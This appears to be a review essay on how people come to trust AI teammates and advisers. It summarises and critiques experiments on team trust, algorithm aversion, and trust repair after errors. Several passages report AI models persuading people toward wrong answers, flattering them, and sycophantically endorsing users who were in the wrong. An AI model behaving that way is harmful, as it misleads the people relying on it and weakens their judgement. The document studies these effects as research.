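People also expect goodwill from human teammates. At the publishing company, a human analyst who wants the book tour to succeed will probably mention a problem that nobody asked about, and the marketing expert may feel obliged to return the favour. These expectations can also hold people back. Ju and Aral (2025) point out in *Collaborating with AI Agents* that norms of fairness discourage people from giving a human partner too much of the work, and that favours create obligations. An AI partner doesn't take offence or need encouragement, so people might feel less warmth towards it and still give it more work.

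Employers who call their AI systems teammates presumably hope that people will show the systems some of this goodwill. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), the psychologist Harris-Watson says research has not yet shown any benefit from the label.

### A colleague on paper

In their publishing-company scenario, Georganta and Ulfert expected an AI newcomer to score lower than a human one on every measure, because people have little experience of AI colleagues and see them as unlike themselves. The AI scored lower on half of the measures. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the trustworthiness of the AI data analyst at 3.75 and the human one at 4.02. Affective trust was 3.58 for the AI and 4.02 for the human, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Cognitive trust was almost the same, at 4.24 for the AI and 4.28 for the human, and participants' choices about how to run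 the team did not differ either.

The result for cognitive trust is easy to explain, because participants knew about the newcomer's skills only from its portfolio, which gave the same information about them under both labels. The higher affective trust in the human is harder to explain. The original team members' portfolios mentioned home towns and hobbies, but the newcomer's did not under either label. Participants had no more evidence of warmth from the human analyst than from the AI, so they must have assumed it. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people saw the AI as outside their own group and expected it to be less able to care.

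The finding that people behave just as trustingly towards an AI teammate as towards a human one is weakly supported. Scores on the behavioural measure could range from 0 to 4 but averaged 0.58, so an AI label had little room to lower them. The scores were also unrelated to the trust ratings, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.12, so they cannot show how trustingly people behaved. About three quarters of the participants were students.

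### Pairs and trios

In the first of two experiments in *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024), 247 pairs recruited at a German university planned a fitness app, with one version for students and one for people over 65. One member of each pair was the designer and the other was the software developer. Each had six facts the other lacked, and they had to share these in a text chat to choose the best options for the app, such as how often to send reminders. They earned more if they chose well.

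In nearly half of the pairs, the researchers told the designer that the software developer was an AI, when it was really another participant. They used this "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the machine, because AI could not yet hold a natural enough conversation at the time. All the software developers, including those presented as human, first practised writing as people would expect a chatbot to write. The second experiment added a marketing expert, forming 106 teams of three, each with at most one supposed AI.

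The table shows the average trust that people reported in the colleague who was, or was not, supposed to be an AI.

| Experiment | Cognitive trust: human | Cognitive trust: AI | Affective trust: human | Affective trust: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined team | 4.28 | 4.24 | 4.02 | 3.58 (significantly lower) |
| Pairs | 4.25 | 3.95 (significantly lower) | 3.51 | 3.40 |
| Trios | 3.95 | 3.93 | 3.44 | 3.21 |

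The pairs showed the opposite pattern to the imagined team. Designers with a supposed AI partner reported less cognitive trust, but not significantly less affective trust. They also identified less with their team (4.66 versus 5.23 out of 7). The two kinds of pair performed about equally well. In the trios, no difference was significant.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the designers had seen their partner's work. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people may expect more of an AI, so the same contribution disappoints them more. The gap in affective trust may have been small because the instructions told everybody to stick to the facts and avoid emotions, which gave human colleagues little chance to be warm. The questionnaire may also be flawed, because the researchers' example of a cognitive statement is about freely sharing ideas, feelings and hopes, which sounds affective. If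 the cognitive scale did include that statement, the questionnaire separates the two kinds of trust less clearly than it appears to.

That split came from an exploratory analysis. The researchers had registered a different prediction in advance, that people would see an AI partner as less trustworthy and therefore trust it less. Their statistical model supported this prediction, but the effect was only 0.13 points, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's simple correlation of 0.01 between team type and perceived trustworthiness.

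The people who played the AI also trusted the designer less than software developers in openly human pairs did, which is more puzzling because they had no reason to think the designer was a machine. Their cognitive trust averaged 3.92, compared with 4.17, and their affective trust averaged 3.29, compared with 3.59. Designers may have been curt with a partner they took for a machine, or pretending to be a machine may make a person feel detached from the team. If the conversations went worse, some of the designers' own lower trust could be a reaction to that and not to the idea of an AI colleague. The researchers checked only that participants knew which kind of team they were in, which doesn't establish that the designers believed their partner was an AI.

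Georganta and Ulfert explain the difference between pairs and trios through group identity. In a pair, the human is alone with a partner of another kind and may struggle to think of the two of them as a group. Two humans and an AI may feel more like an ordinary team with one unusual member. Other possible explanations are less psychological. Each member of a trio held four facts instead of six, so the humans depended less on the AI. They could also see how another human responded to it. A later section covers how colleagues pass on their trust.

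Team size may not be the cause, because the pairs and trios came from two separate experiments and participants were not randomly assigned between them. The second experiment recruited some of its participants at a Dutch university and had fewer than half as many teams. The gap in cognitive trust was 0.30 in pairs and 0.02 in trios, but the published averages imply that a difference this large between those gaps would occur by chance about one time in thirteen if team size had no effect. For affective trust, the gap was larger in trios than in pairs. A second human could plausibly make people more comfortable with an AI colleague, but these experiments do not establish that.

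### When people don't know what their teammate is

Other researchers used the opposite deception and presented a real AI as a human. In two experiments in *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023), participants worked with an AI on chess puzzles and on the design of a truss, a framework that supports a bridge or roof, but some thought their teammate was another person. Participants accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. The joint results depended on how good the teammate was, and whether participants thought it was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

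Unlike the trust questionnaires, this experiment measured what people did, but it used tasks that suit a machine. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, so people had little reason to prefer a stranger's move. The result fits the meta-analyses' finding that people favour AI where they think it is more capable, and it probably does not extend to work where they doubt that it is. *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* warns against disguising an AI as a human. This seems reasonable because the disguise made people less willing to accept the AI's decisions and did not improve the results.

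Believing that a teammate is artificial can affect how well people work. In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, participants who thought the third member of their team was artificial performed worse than those who thought it was human, except on the hardest task, where they performed better. This reversal makes it risky to draw a general rule from the result.

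People often cannot tell whether a teammate is an AI or a human. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed AI members in online groups of three without telling the 905 participants that some teammates might be AI. Each group chatted for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking salvaged items by their usefulness after a crash in a freezing wilderness, discussing whose life a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. The researchers instructed the AI members either to be supportive, offering plenty of encouragement and favoring consensus, or to be contrarian, frequently asking questions and raising objections.

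Afterwards, participants correctly identified AI members as AI 31 per cent of the time and mistook humans for AI 28 per cent of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The AI's manner still affected them. Groups of two humans and a contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups on psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up or admit a mistake without being punished. Independent raters also scored the quality of their discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and did not significantly change psychological safety. The main results held after Yan and colleagues controlled for how well participants had spotted the AI.

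An AI teammate can be useful even when it is unpleasant to work with. In the wilderness task, participants repeated the ranking on their own after the discussion. Those who had talked to a human and a contrarian AI improved more than those who had talked to two humans. People who had talked to two supportive AIs also improved more, so disagreement was not the only thing that helped. On the other two tasks, the AI members made no significant difference to individual performance.

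The experiment had no human contrarians, so it can't show whether people would forgive a person for the same behaviour. It does suggest that how an AI behaves may matter more than the AI label. The contrarian's effect on psychological safety was nearly twice as large, in standard deviations, as the label's effect on cognitive trust in the pairs, although this comparison is rough because the measures differ.

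An AI can also influence a team that has a low opinion of it. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, teams picked up words that an AI assistant had introduced, including words with little bearing on the task. They did so even when they recognised that the AI was unhelpful, did not trust it and did not consider it a real member of the team. A questionnaire about trust would not detect this influence.

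### Outvoted by two AIs

Hu, Zhang and colleagues studied teams in which AI members voted on decisions as well as making suggestions. In their experiment, described in Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025), 175 engineering students each designed a bridge with two AI teammates called Alex and Taylor. In each of 30 rounds, all three members proposed a change to the structure and then voted, and the team carried out the majority's choice. The student then saw whether the change had been good or bad for the bridge. The researchers varied how the AIs voted and how often they were wrong.

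Students did not react with strong negative emotions to being outvoted when the team's choice turned out well. But their confidence in their own judgement rose and fell in ways that did not match whether the team's choice had been better or worse than their own. According to Psychology Today, confidence went up when poorly performing AIs outvoted the student. Some of that rise could be reasonable, since a student who loses the vote and then sees the bridge get worse has reason to trust their own judgement more, but it becomes a problem if the student stops listening when the AIs are right.

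A single AI that was often wrong damaged the team's performance, even though it had only one of the three votes. It also reduced the students' trust, according to Psychology Today. Because every student worked with two AIs, the experiment doesn't show how they would have felt about being outvoted by two humans. Earlier research on human teams found that conflict can provoke negative emotions, but those teams had different members, tasks and stakes.

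### Teams with working AI agents

The members of these teams had little time to get to know one another. Georganta and Ulfert's pairs spent about an hour on the whole experiment, and the groups with undisclosed AI members talked for ten minutes. Affective trust between colleagues usually takes much longer to develop, so a low score after an hour is weak evidence of how people will feel after a year. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 experiments on human-AI teams and called for studies that follow teams over time and in real settings.

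Recent experiments use AI agents that do a real share of the work. Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, either with another person or with an AI agent. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures. It could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad.

People were more businesslike with an AI agent than with a human teammate. Those working with the agent sent 56 per cent more messages, and a larger share of these were suggestions, instructions and plans. Human pairs used more of their messages to build rapport and express concern. Teams with an agent also made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17 per cent more work to their partner. They produced 50 per cent more ads per worker, with better text but worse pictures.

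People relied more on a partner they had less of a personal relationship with. This doesn't necessarily mean they trusted it more, since someone may leave an AI's text alone because it is good, because giving an instruction is easier than editing, or because the job doesn't matter much to them. People who delegated more got better text but not better pictures, which suggests that the benefit depended on what the agent was good at. Participants chose how much to delegate, so this comparison can't show that delegating caused the improvement.

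Friendly conversation was associated with higher productivity in human pairs but lower productivity in teams with an AI agent. If that holds more widely, a lack of affective trust may harm a team's output less when the partner is an AI, though it may do harm in other ways. In *Coordinating Minds*, an experiment that randomly assigned students to teams with or without an AI collaborator, the human-only teams reported learning more from one another and giving everybody's ideas more consideration.

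Most participants in these experiments had no particular skill at the task, but *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players. They formed nine teams and picked two AI teammates for each round from a pool of 16. They played for points against other teams and could learn from earlier rounds which AIs were good.

In the first of the tournament's two question types, any team member, human or AI, could buzz in and answer alone, but a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. Teammates shouted or glared at a human who buzzed too early, but muted an AI that did the same. One AI heard the beginning of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

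In the second type, the humans agreed on an answer first, then saw what both AIs suggested and decided together. Muted AIs still made suggestions, so a team could doubt an AI's judgement about when to speak but still use its knowledge. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that ability is specific to a domain.

The players handled both decisions fairly well. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout. On the second type of question, the researchers put under-reliance (missing a correct suggestion) at 3.9 per cent and over-reliance (dropping a correct answer for a wrong one) at 1.7 per cent. Humans and AIs together did better than either alone.

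The players had good reason to be cautious, because the accuracy of individual AI agents ranged from about 30 to 80 per cent. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. An expert who overrules an AI like that will often be right, but the same habit would lose a team more points if its AI were nearly always correct.

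## How trust grows with a track record and falls after errors

The quiz players could tell their better AI teammates from their worse ones because they had seen earlier answers turn out right or wrong. When trust is based on experience, a person starts with an expectation about the adviser and revises it after seeing how each piece of advice turns out. The team at the publishing company might start by assuming that the AI agent is good with figures. The agent forecasts 140 tickets for the opening night, the box office sells 95, and the marketing expert gives less weight to the forecast for the next stop on the tour.

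The loop can go wrong in several places. The team may have expected too much of the AI, so that an ordinary error looks like a failure. The sales figures may arrive months late. Even then, the team may learn little from them about the advice, because if it moves the opening night to the smaller city, it never finds out how many tickets the larger one would have sold.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

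The claim that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read about past applicants and predicted how each had done compared with classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

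First, some participants saw the model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results. Others made their own predictions and saw the results, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students. Each of these ten predictions earned $1 if it was within five percentiles of the true result.

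The model predicted more accurately than people, whose errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger in the three experiments on students and nearly twice as large in two experiments on airline traffic. But in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, people who had seen the model's predictions chose it less often than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's predictions, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even they chose the model less often than people who had not seen its predictions, although the difference was not significant in one experiment. Seeing a human's errors did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

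Much of the confidence that people lost in the model was undeserved, although the paper's subtitle says that they "erroneously avoid algorithms". In the first experiment, the control group guessed that 47 per cent of the model's predictions would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while people who had watched only the model guessed 28 per cent. Judging by the bonuses on offer, the true figure was about 18 per cent, so watching the model had made people's opinion of it more accurate. The problem was that they overrated themselves. They guessed that 33 per cent of their own predictions would be that close, when the true figure was about 14 per cent. They gave these estimates after making their choice, so some may have been justifying it.

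People's reactions to human and machine errors also differ less when the human is a stranger. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant. Compared with the control group, people who had seen only the model's predictions had 0.44 points less confidence in the model on a 1-to-5 scale, and people who had seen only the stranger's had 0.32 points less confidence in the stranger. The difference was larger among people who had seen both, who had 0.43 points less confidence in the model and 0.14 points less in the stranger.

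Later work has narrowed the claim further. Logg and colleagues pointed out that people who had not seen the algorithm's mistakes tended to prefer it. Participants in the 2015 experiments also had to hand over all ten predictions or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Most people who work with an AI can modify its forecasts or choose which ones to follow.

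Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, see algorithm appreciation and aversion as successive stages. In their first experiment, with 189 people, participants favoured an algorithmic financial adviser over a human one. In the second, 294 people received advice over three rounds, and a single error accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in their trust. Trust fell more steeply among people who knew more about finance. This would explain how the same person can prefer an algorithm at first and avoid it after an error.

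### Learning from five conversations

An error in a percentile is easy to see once the true figure is known, but a chatbot can argue for its answer, which may make its record harder to judge. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, with predictions and analyses registered in advance.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a text chat, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The students were told in the instructions that the advisor might be wrong, but not that it was an AI.

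The researchers instructed GPT-4.5, the adviser, to argue for whichever answer they assigned. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the correct answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer. It persuaded 95 per cent of students to switch if it had been right every time before and 80 per cent if it had been right half the time. After four wrong answers in a row, it still persuaded 61 per cent.

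Some of these students might have switched without any persuasion, because the researchers had chosen a question that each student was unsure about. Somebody with no idea of the answer could easily choose the other one on a second attempt, while somebody who is certain would not. Jones and colleagues therefore calculated a chance rate for each student:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) / 2

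Confidence runs from 0 (a pure guess) to 1 (certainty). The students' average confidence on the fifth question was 0.21, which gives a chance rate of about 40 per cent. The adviser that had always been wrong therefore beat chance by about 21 percentage points. The success rates of the perfect and always-wrong advisers differed significantly, but the mixed adviser's rate did not differ significantly from either.

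In the second experiment, 128 students did the same thing without learning the correct answers. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and used a harder test. The last question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a *static hint* instead of having a conversation. The hint was one line stating which answer was correct, with no reasons.

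The table shows how often students switched to the adviser's answer on the last question, according to its record on the first four.

| Experiment | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% | about 40% |
| 2: conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 40% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% | about 3% |
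| 3: conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% | about 3% |
| 3: static hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% | about 3% |
| 3: static hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% | about 3% |

Without feedback, students did not learn to tell a good adviser from a bad one. The bad adviser's lead in the third experiment, 48 per cent to 38, could be due to chance.

With feedback, the students learned to trust the adviser, which was reasonable given its record. But that trust led them to over-rely on it the first time it was wrong. Two thirds of those who had seen it get four questions right then gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of.

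Students found conversations much more persuasive than static hints overall (42 per cent versus 17), but a good record helped both, and on the main measure it did not help conversations significantly more. People may therefore treat an AI's record as a sign of how often to believe it, without needing to have built up a relationship with it over several chats.

Students without feedback did notice some bad arguments. In the early conversations of the second experiment, the always-right adviser persuaded them in 83 per cent of disagreements and the always-wrong one in 53 per cent. Afterwards they rated the always-wrong adviser as having made more errors. But on the last question, they followed both about equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

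Even students who received feedback could not tell why the adviser was always wrong, or, in Mayer and colleagues' terms, whether it lacked ability or integrity. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated honest errors 5.7 and instructions to mislead them 5.9 as explanations. The distinction matters because a lack of ability at physics puzzles might not affect advice on other subjects, whereas an intention to deceive would.

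### AI advisers compared with human ones

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the AI advisers with people. They recruited adults online and paired some of them, and one person in each pair tried to persuade the other. The rest talked to GPT-5. All 263 people who received advice also got feedback, and their advisers had been right either always or half the time.

Across all the conversations, including those where the adviser already agreed with the participant, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent. The AI had an advantage even before it had a track record. When adviser and participant disagreed on the first question, the AI persuaded 83 per cent of participants and the human adviser persuaded 50 per cent.

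The AI's record also mattered more than a human adviser's. On the last question, an AI that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of people, compared with 55 per cent for one that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors therefore seem to reduce an AI's influence more than a person's, as Dietvorst and colleagues' work suggests. But the AI had so much more influence at the start that even with a mixed record it was no less persuasive than a human.

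The experiment does not show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, although 94 per cent of those who had talked to the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers were also a weaker comparison than knowledgeable colleagues would be. They were ordinary participants who often knew no more than the person they were advising, and nearly half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a correct answer, they said something false in 35 per cent of conversations, for example that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Such false statements may have lost them the trust they had earned by being right.

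The result also differs from that of the donation experiment, where there was no correct answer and people gave similar amounts whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

In all four experiments, trust in the AI was high from the start and did not clearly rise with a good record, and experience mostly gave people reasons to withdraw trust. The change from 83 per cent on the first question to 90 per cent on the last was not significant on the registered test, although a less formal comparison that accounted for how often the AI was right showed a rise.

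The settings favoured persuasion. The first three experiments used students at one American university, nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and the questions were ones people often get wrong. All five conversations took place in one sitting. The AI had also been instructed to persuade, whereas a normal assistant makes most of its mistakes by accident and may admit doubt. An adviser that is always wrong is particularly artificial, because on a question with two answers people could do the opposite of what it recommends. An adviser that is right half the time is more realistic, and it too was as persuasive as a perfect one when students received no feedback.

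### Judging an adviser without seeing outcomes

People often consult an AI because they do not know the answer, so they cannot easily check whether it was right and may judge the advice by how it sounds instead. According to DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), 300 people who did not know the source of medical advice found an AI's answers more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, describes what appears to be the same study more cautiously, reporting that people rated accurate AI answers highest. They rated inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors' answers, which still suggests that patients may not notice bad advice.

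Experience can help people resist incorrect advice that is fluently written. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a diagnostic task in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. The researcher Xu explains that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while novices may treat the explanation itself as evidence. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, people who considered themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade. Those who reported enjoying effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which suggests that knowledge is of limited use unless people apply it to the argument they are given.

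Flattery may also make an AI more persuasive. Jones and colleagues had an AI model classify what was said in 3,563 conversations. The odds that the AI would persuade someone who disagreed with it were about 55 per cent higher when it had flattered them, and about two and a half times as high when the flattery came in its opening message. The AI may have flattered people who already seemed to be changing their minds, so the analysis does not prove that flattery persuaded them. Flattery is not essential, since GPT-5 used it in only 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive.

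Another clue to an adviser's accuracy is whether the adviser agrees with you, and it can be a sensible one to use. Suppose the marketing expert is right about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the expert's, will agree with the expert on 66 per cent of them. An adviser who tosses a coin will agree on only 50 per cent. So the expert could identify the better adviser without learning the answers. If the expert is right only half the time, though, both advisers will agree with the expert on 50 per cent of the questions, and the expert can't use agreement to tell them apart.

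Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. The students had been wrong about half of the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with them on half. This may be why the students learned nothing without feedback, although people in some earlier experiments with human advisers had learned something. Someone judging an AI on a subject they know well might do better.

Agreement is useful evidence only if the adviser reached its view independently. An AI that adapts its answer to the user will agree often, however poor its judgement. Agreeing with users or flattering them too much is called *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the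 writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Some read an AI response that took that person's side, and others read one that did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the AI either to affirm what people had done or not to.

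People who had discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who had talked to the other AI. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The imagined conflict produced the same pattern, with larger effects on what people thought they should do. People had not seen whether the sycophantic AI's advice worked, so their trust in it must have come from the conversation itself. Training models on users' ratings may make the problem worse by rewarding the answers that people like.

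The experiments measured intentions, and nobody followed up to see who apologised. They also compared support for the user with a lack of it. An adviser can share someone's conclusion without sharing their reasons, or the reverse, and this comparison does not show which of the two people respond to.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement about what to do from agreement about why. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed each person eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For a person who puts family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because children need a parent who is present. Another gave the same recommendation, but its reason was that saying no now leaves one free for a bigger job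 later. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help the family.

When people chose which adviser they would want to ask, 40 per cent of their choices went to the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 31 per cent to the one that matched them on both, and 29 per cent to the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues conclude that people do not always want an AI to agree with their preferred outcome.

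The result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Two of the three advisers recommended the decision that fitted the person's values, and together they received 60 per cent of the choices. People who wanted that decision were split between two advisers, while those who wanted the opposite had only one to choose. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire without asking what they would do, so some people who chose the dissenting adviser may have agreed with it.

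When people considered giving the advisers work to do, the adviser that shared both their values and their decision gained about 13 percentage points relative to the one that shared only their values. The share of people who chose no adviser also rose, from 12 per cent when the AI would only be consulted to 38 per cent when it would act for them. People may enjoy hearing a different opinion from an adviser but be more careful about letting it send an email for them.

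### Doctors who had the evidence

Seeing outcomes does not always solve the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

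Patients had a 70 per cent chance of recovery with the drug and a 20 per cent chance without it, whichever label they had. But the doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both types, but the doctors' average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

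Part of the explanation may be that the doctors' own decisions made the labels look right. More of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug, so with these treatment rates about 65 per cent of them would have recovered, compared with about 48 per cent of the others. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare patients who got the drug under one label with patients who got it under the other. This is harder than noticing which type of patient did better.

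In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the "low sensitivity" patients. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, when the correct answer was zero. They left most of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had many chances to see people recover without the drug.

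The doctors had good reason to follow the labels at first, since they had no other information about the patients, but they should have changed their minds over the 60 cases. How reliable they considered the AI did not significantly affect how they gave the drug, so this is another case where stated trust did not predict reliance.

The experiments do not show that the doctors believed the labels because they came from an AI. No group saw labels from a human expert, and Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier among anonymous internet users who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. Real doctors would also know a patient's history and could look up trials of the drug.

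In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students learned directly whether the adviser had been right, but the doctors learned only whether a patient had recovered and had to work out for themselves what this implied about the AI. Feedback at work is usually more like what the doctors got. For example, a well-attended opening night would not show the publisher's team that the AI agent had chosen the better city.

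### Regaining trust after an error

When people notice an error, an AI can try to repair trust by apologising, explaining what happened, promising to do better or performing better next time. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* distinguishes failures of competence, integrity and benevolence, which correspond to Mayer and colleagues' three parts of trustworthiness. Basing a forecast on old sales figures is a failure of competence, while hiding that the figures were old would be a failure of integrity. Most research on trust repair concerns failures of competence, and much of it uses robots.

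Apologies can help restore trust, but researchers disagree about whether the machine should accept the blame. When a machine fails because it lacks competence, an apology that accepts the blame restores more trust than one that blames something else, according to research cited in *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop*. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which explanations worked best when the robot blamed outside causes. It also cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. The best approach probably depends on the kind of failure and on whether people believe the excuse.

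Denying an error can damage trust more than saying nothing, and breaking a promise to improve reduces trust more than failing again after a simpler attempt to repair trust, according to studies cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). Apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as errors accumulate.

Explanations have worked better, particularly alongside an apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) lists that combination among the most effective for robots. In Han and Ko's experiment on financial advice, explanations after an error restored trust, with some evidence that it rose above its original level. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and recovered more after the explanation.

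It makes sense for people to trust an adviser more after a mistake than before it if the explanation tells them when the adviser is likely to fail, because they can then rely on it elsewhere. But an explanation does not make the next forecast more accurate, and Jones and colleagues' adviser could explain wrong answers very convincingly, so the added trust may be misplaced.

Better performance is stronger evidence than words that a problem has been fixed. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) summarises research in which no purely verbal repair fully restored trust after repeated errors, but demonstrating that the system had improved could raise trust above its starting level. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 20 per cent of people who had seen a chatbot invent information said that their trust would depend on its future performance, compared with about 12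 per cent of those who had seen an ordinary factual error.

An AI's improvement can restore trust only if people see it. If the marketing expert stops asking for forecasts after the disappointing opening night, the AI agent could be right about every later stop on the tour without regaining any trust. This is more likely to happen to an AI adviser that people can ignore than to an AI teammate, whose figures keep appearing in meetings even if people no longer believe them.

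## How endorsement by colleagues and professionals changes trust in an AI

A marketing expert who has stopped asking the AI agent for forecasts may start again if the financial adviser, who kept using them for later stops on the tour, mentions that most were close to the actual results. The expert then learns something about the agent without having to test it. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) argues that trust depends partly on reputation and on the talk that creates it, including gossip, and that this may matter more as AI systems become more autonomous.

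How much the expert should learn depends on the colleague. Say the expert thinks it equally likely that the agent forecasts well or badly. If the financial adviser would recommend nine in ten good agents but only three in ten bad ones, the recommendation should raise the expert's belief that this agent is good from 50 to 75 per cent:

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the adviser likes all new software and would recommend nine in ten agents of either kind, the expert's belief should stay at 50 per cent.

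The adviser's approval can also protect the expert from blame, whatever the agent's quality. If the forecast turns out badly, the expert can say that the adviser relied on it too. This protection is useful even if the adviser can't tell a good forecast from a bad one.

### When a teammate trusts the AI

Erengin, Briker and De Jong (2025), in *You, Me, and the AI*, studied whether people pick up trust in an AI from a human teammate. In an online experiment, they measured how trustworthy people with work experience found an AI without a physical body. In an observational study with incentives, they measured how trustingly people behaved towards an AI with one. In both studies, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. The link disappeared when participants thought the teammate was less trustworthy.

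Only the experiment can support the claim that a teammate's view changes a person's trust, and it measured opinions of the AI. The observational study measured behaviour, but two people who work with the same machine see the same successes and mistakes, so they may trust it equally without influencing each other. The vanishing link is some evidence against this explanation, because shared experience should produce similar trust whatever the two people think of each other. This evidence is not conclusive, because people may also lose respect for a colleague if they think the colleague's opinion of the machine is wrong.

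Ignoring an untrustworthy colleague makes sense by the calculation above, as long as people judge the colleague on the right quality. The editor at the publishing company might be kind and honest but unable to judge a sales forecast. Mayer and colleagues argue that ability is specific to a domain, and this applies to the person who recommends an AI as much as to the AI.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included AI. They asked how people reacted when a teammate spread trust or distrust in an AI teammate. Both spread more readily when they came from somebody trustworthy. Interviews can show how people explain a change of mind, but not how large the change was or how often it happened.

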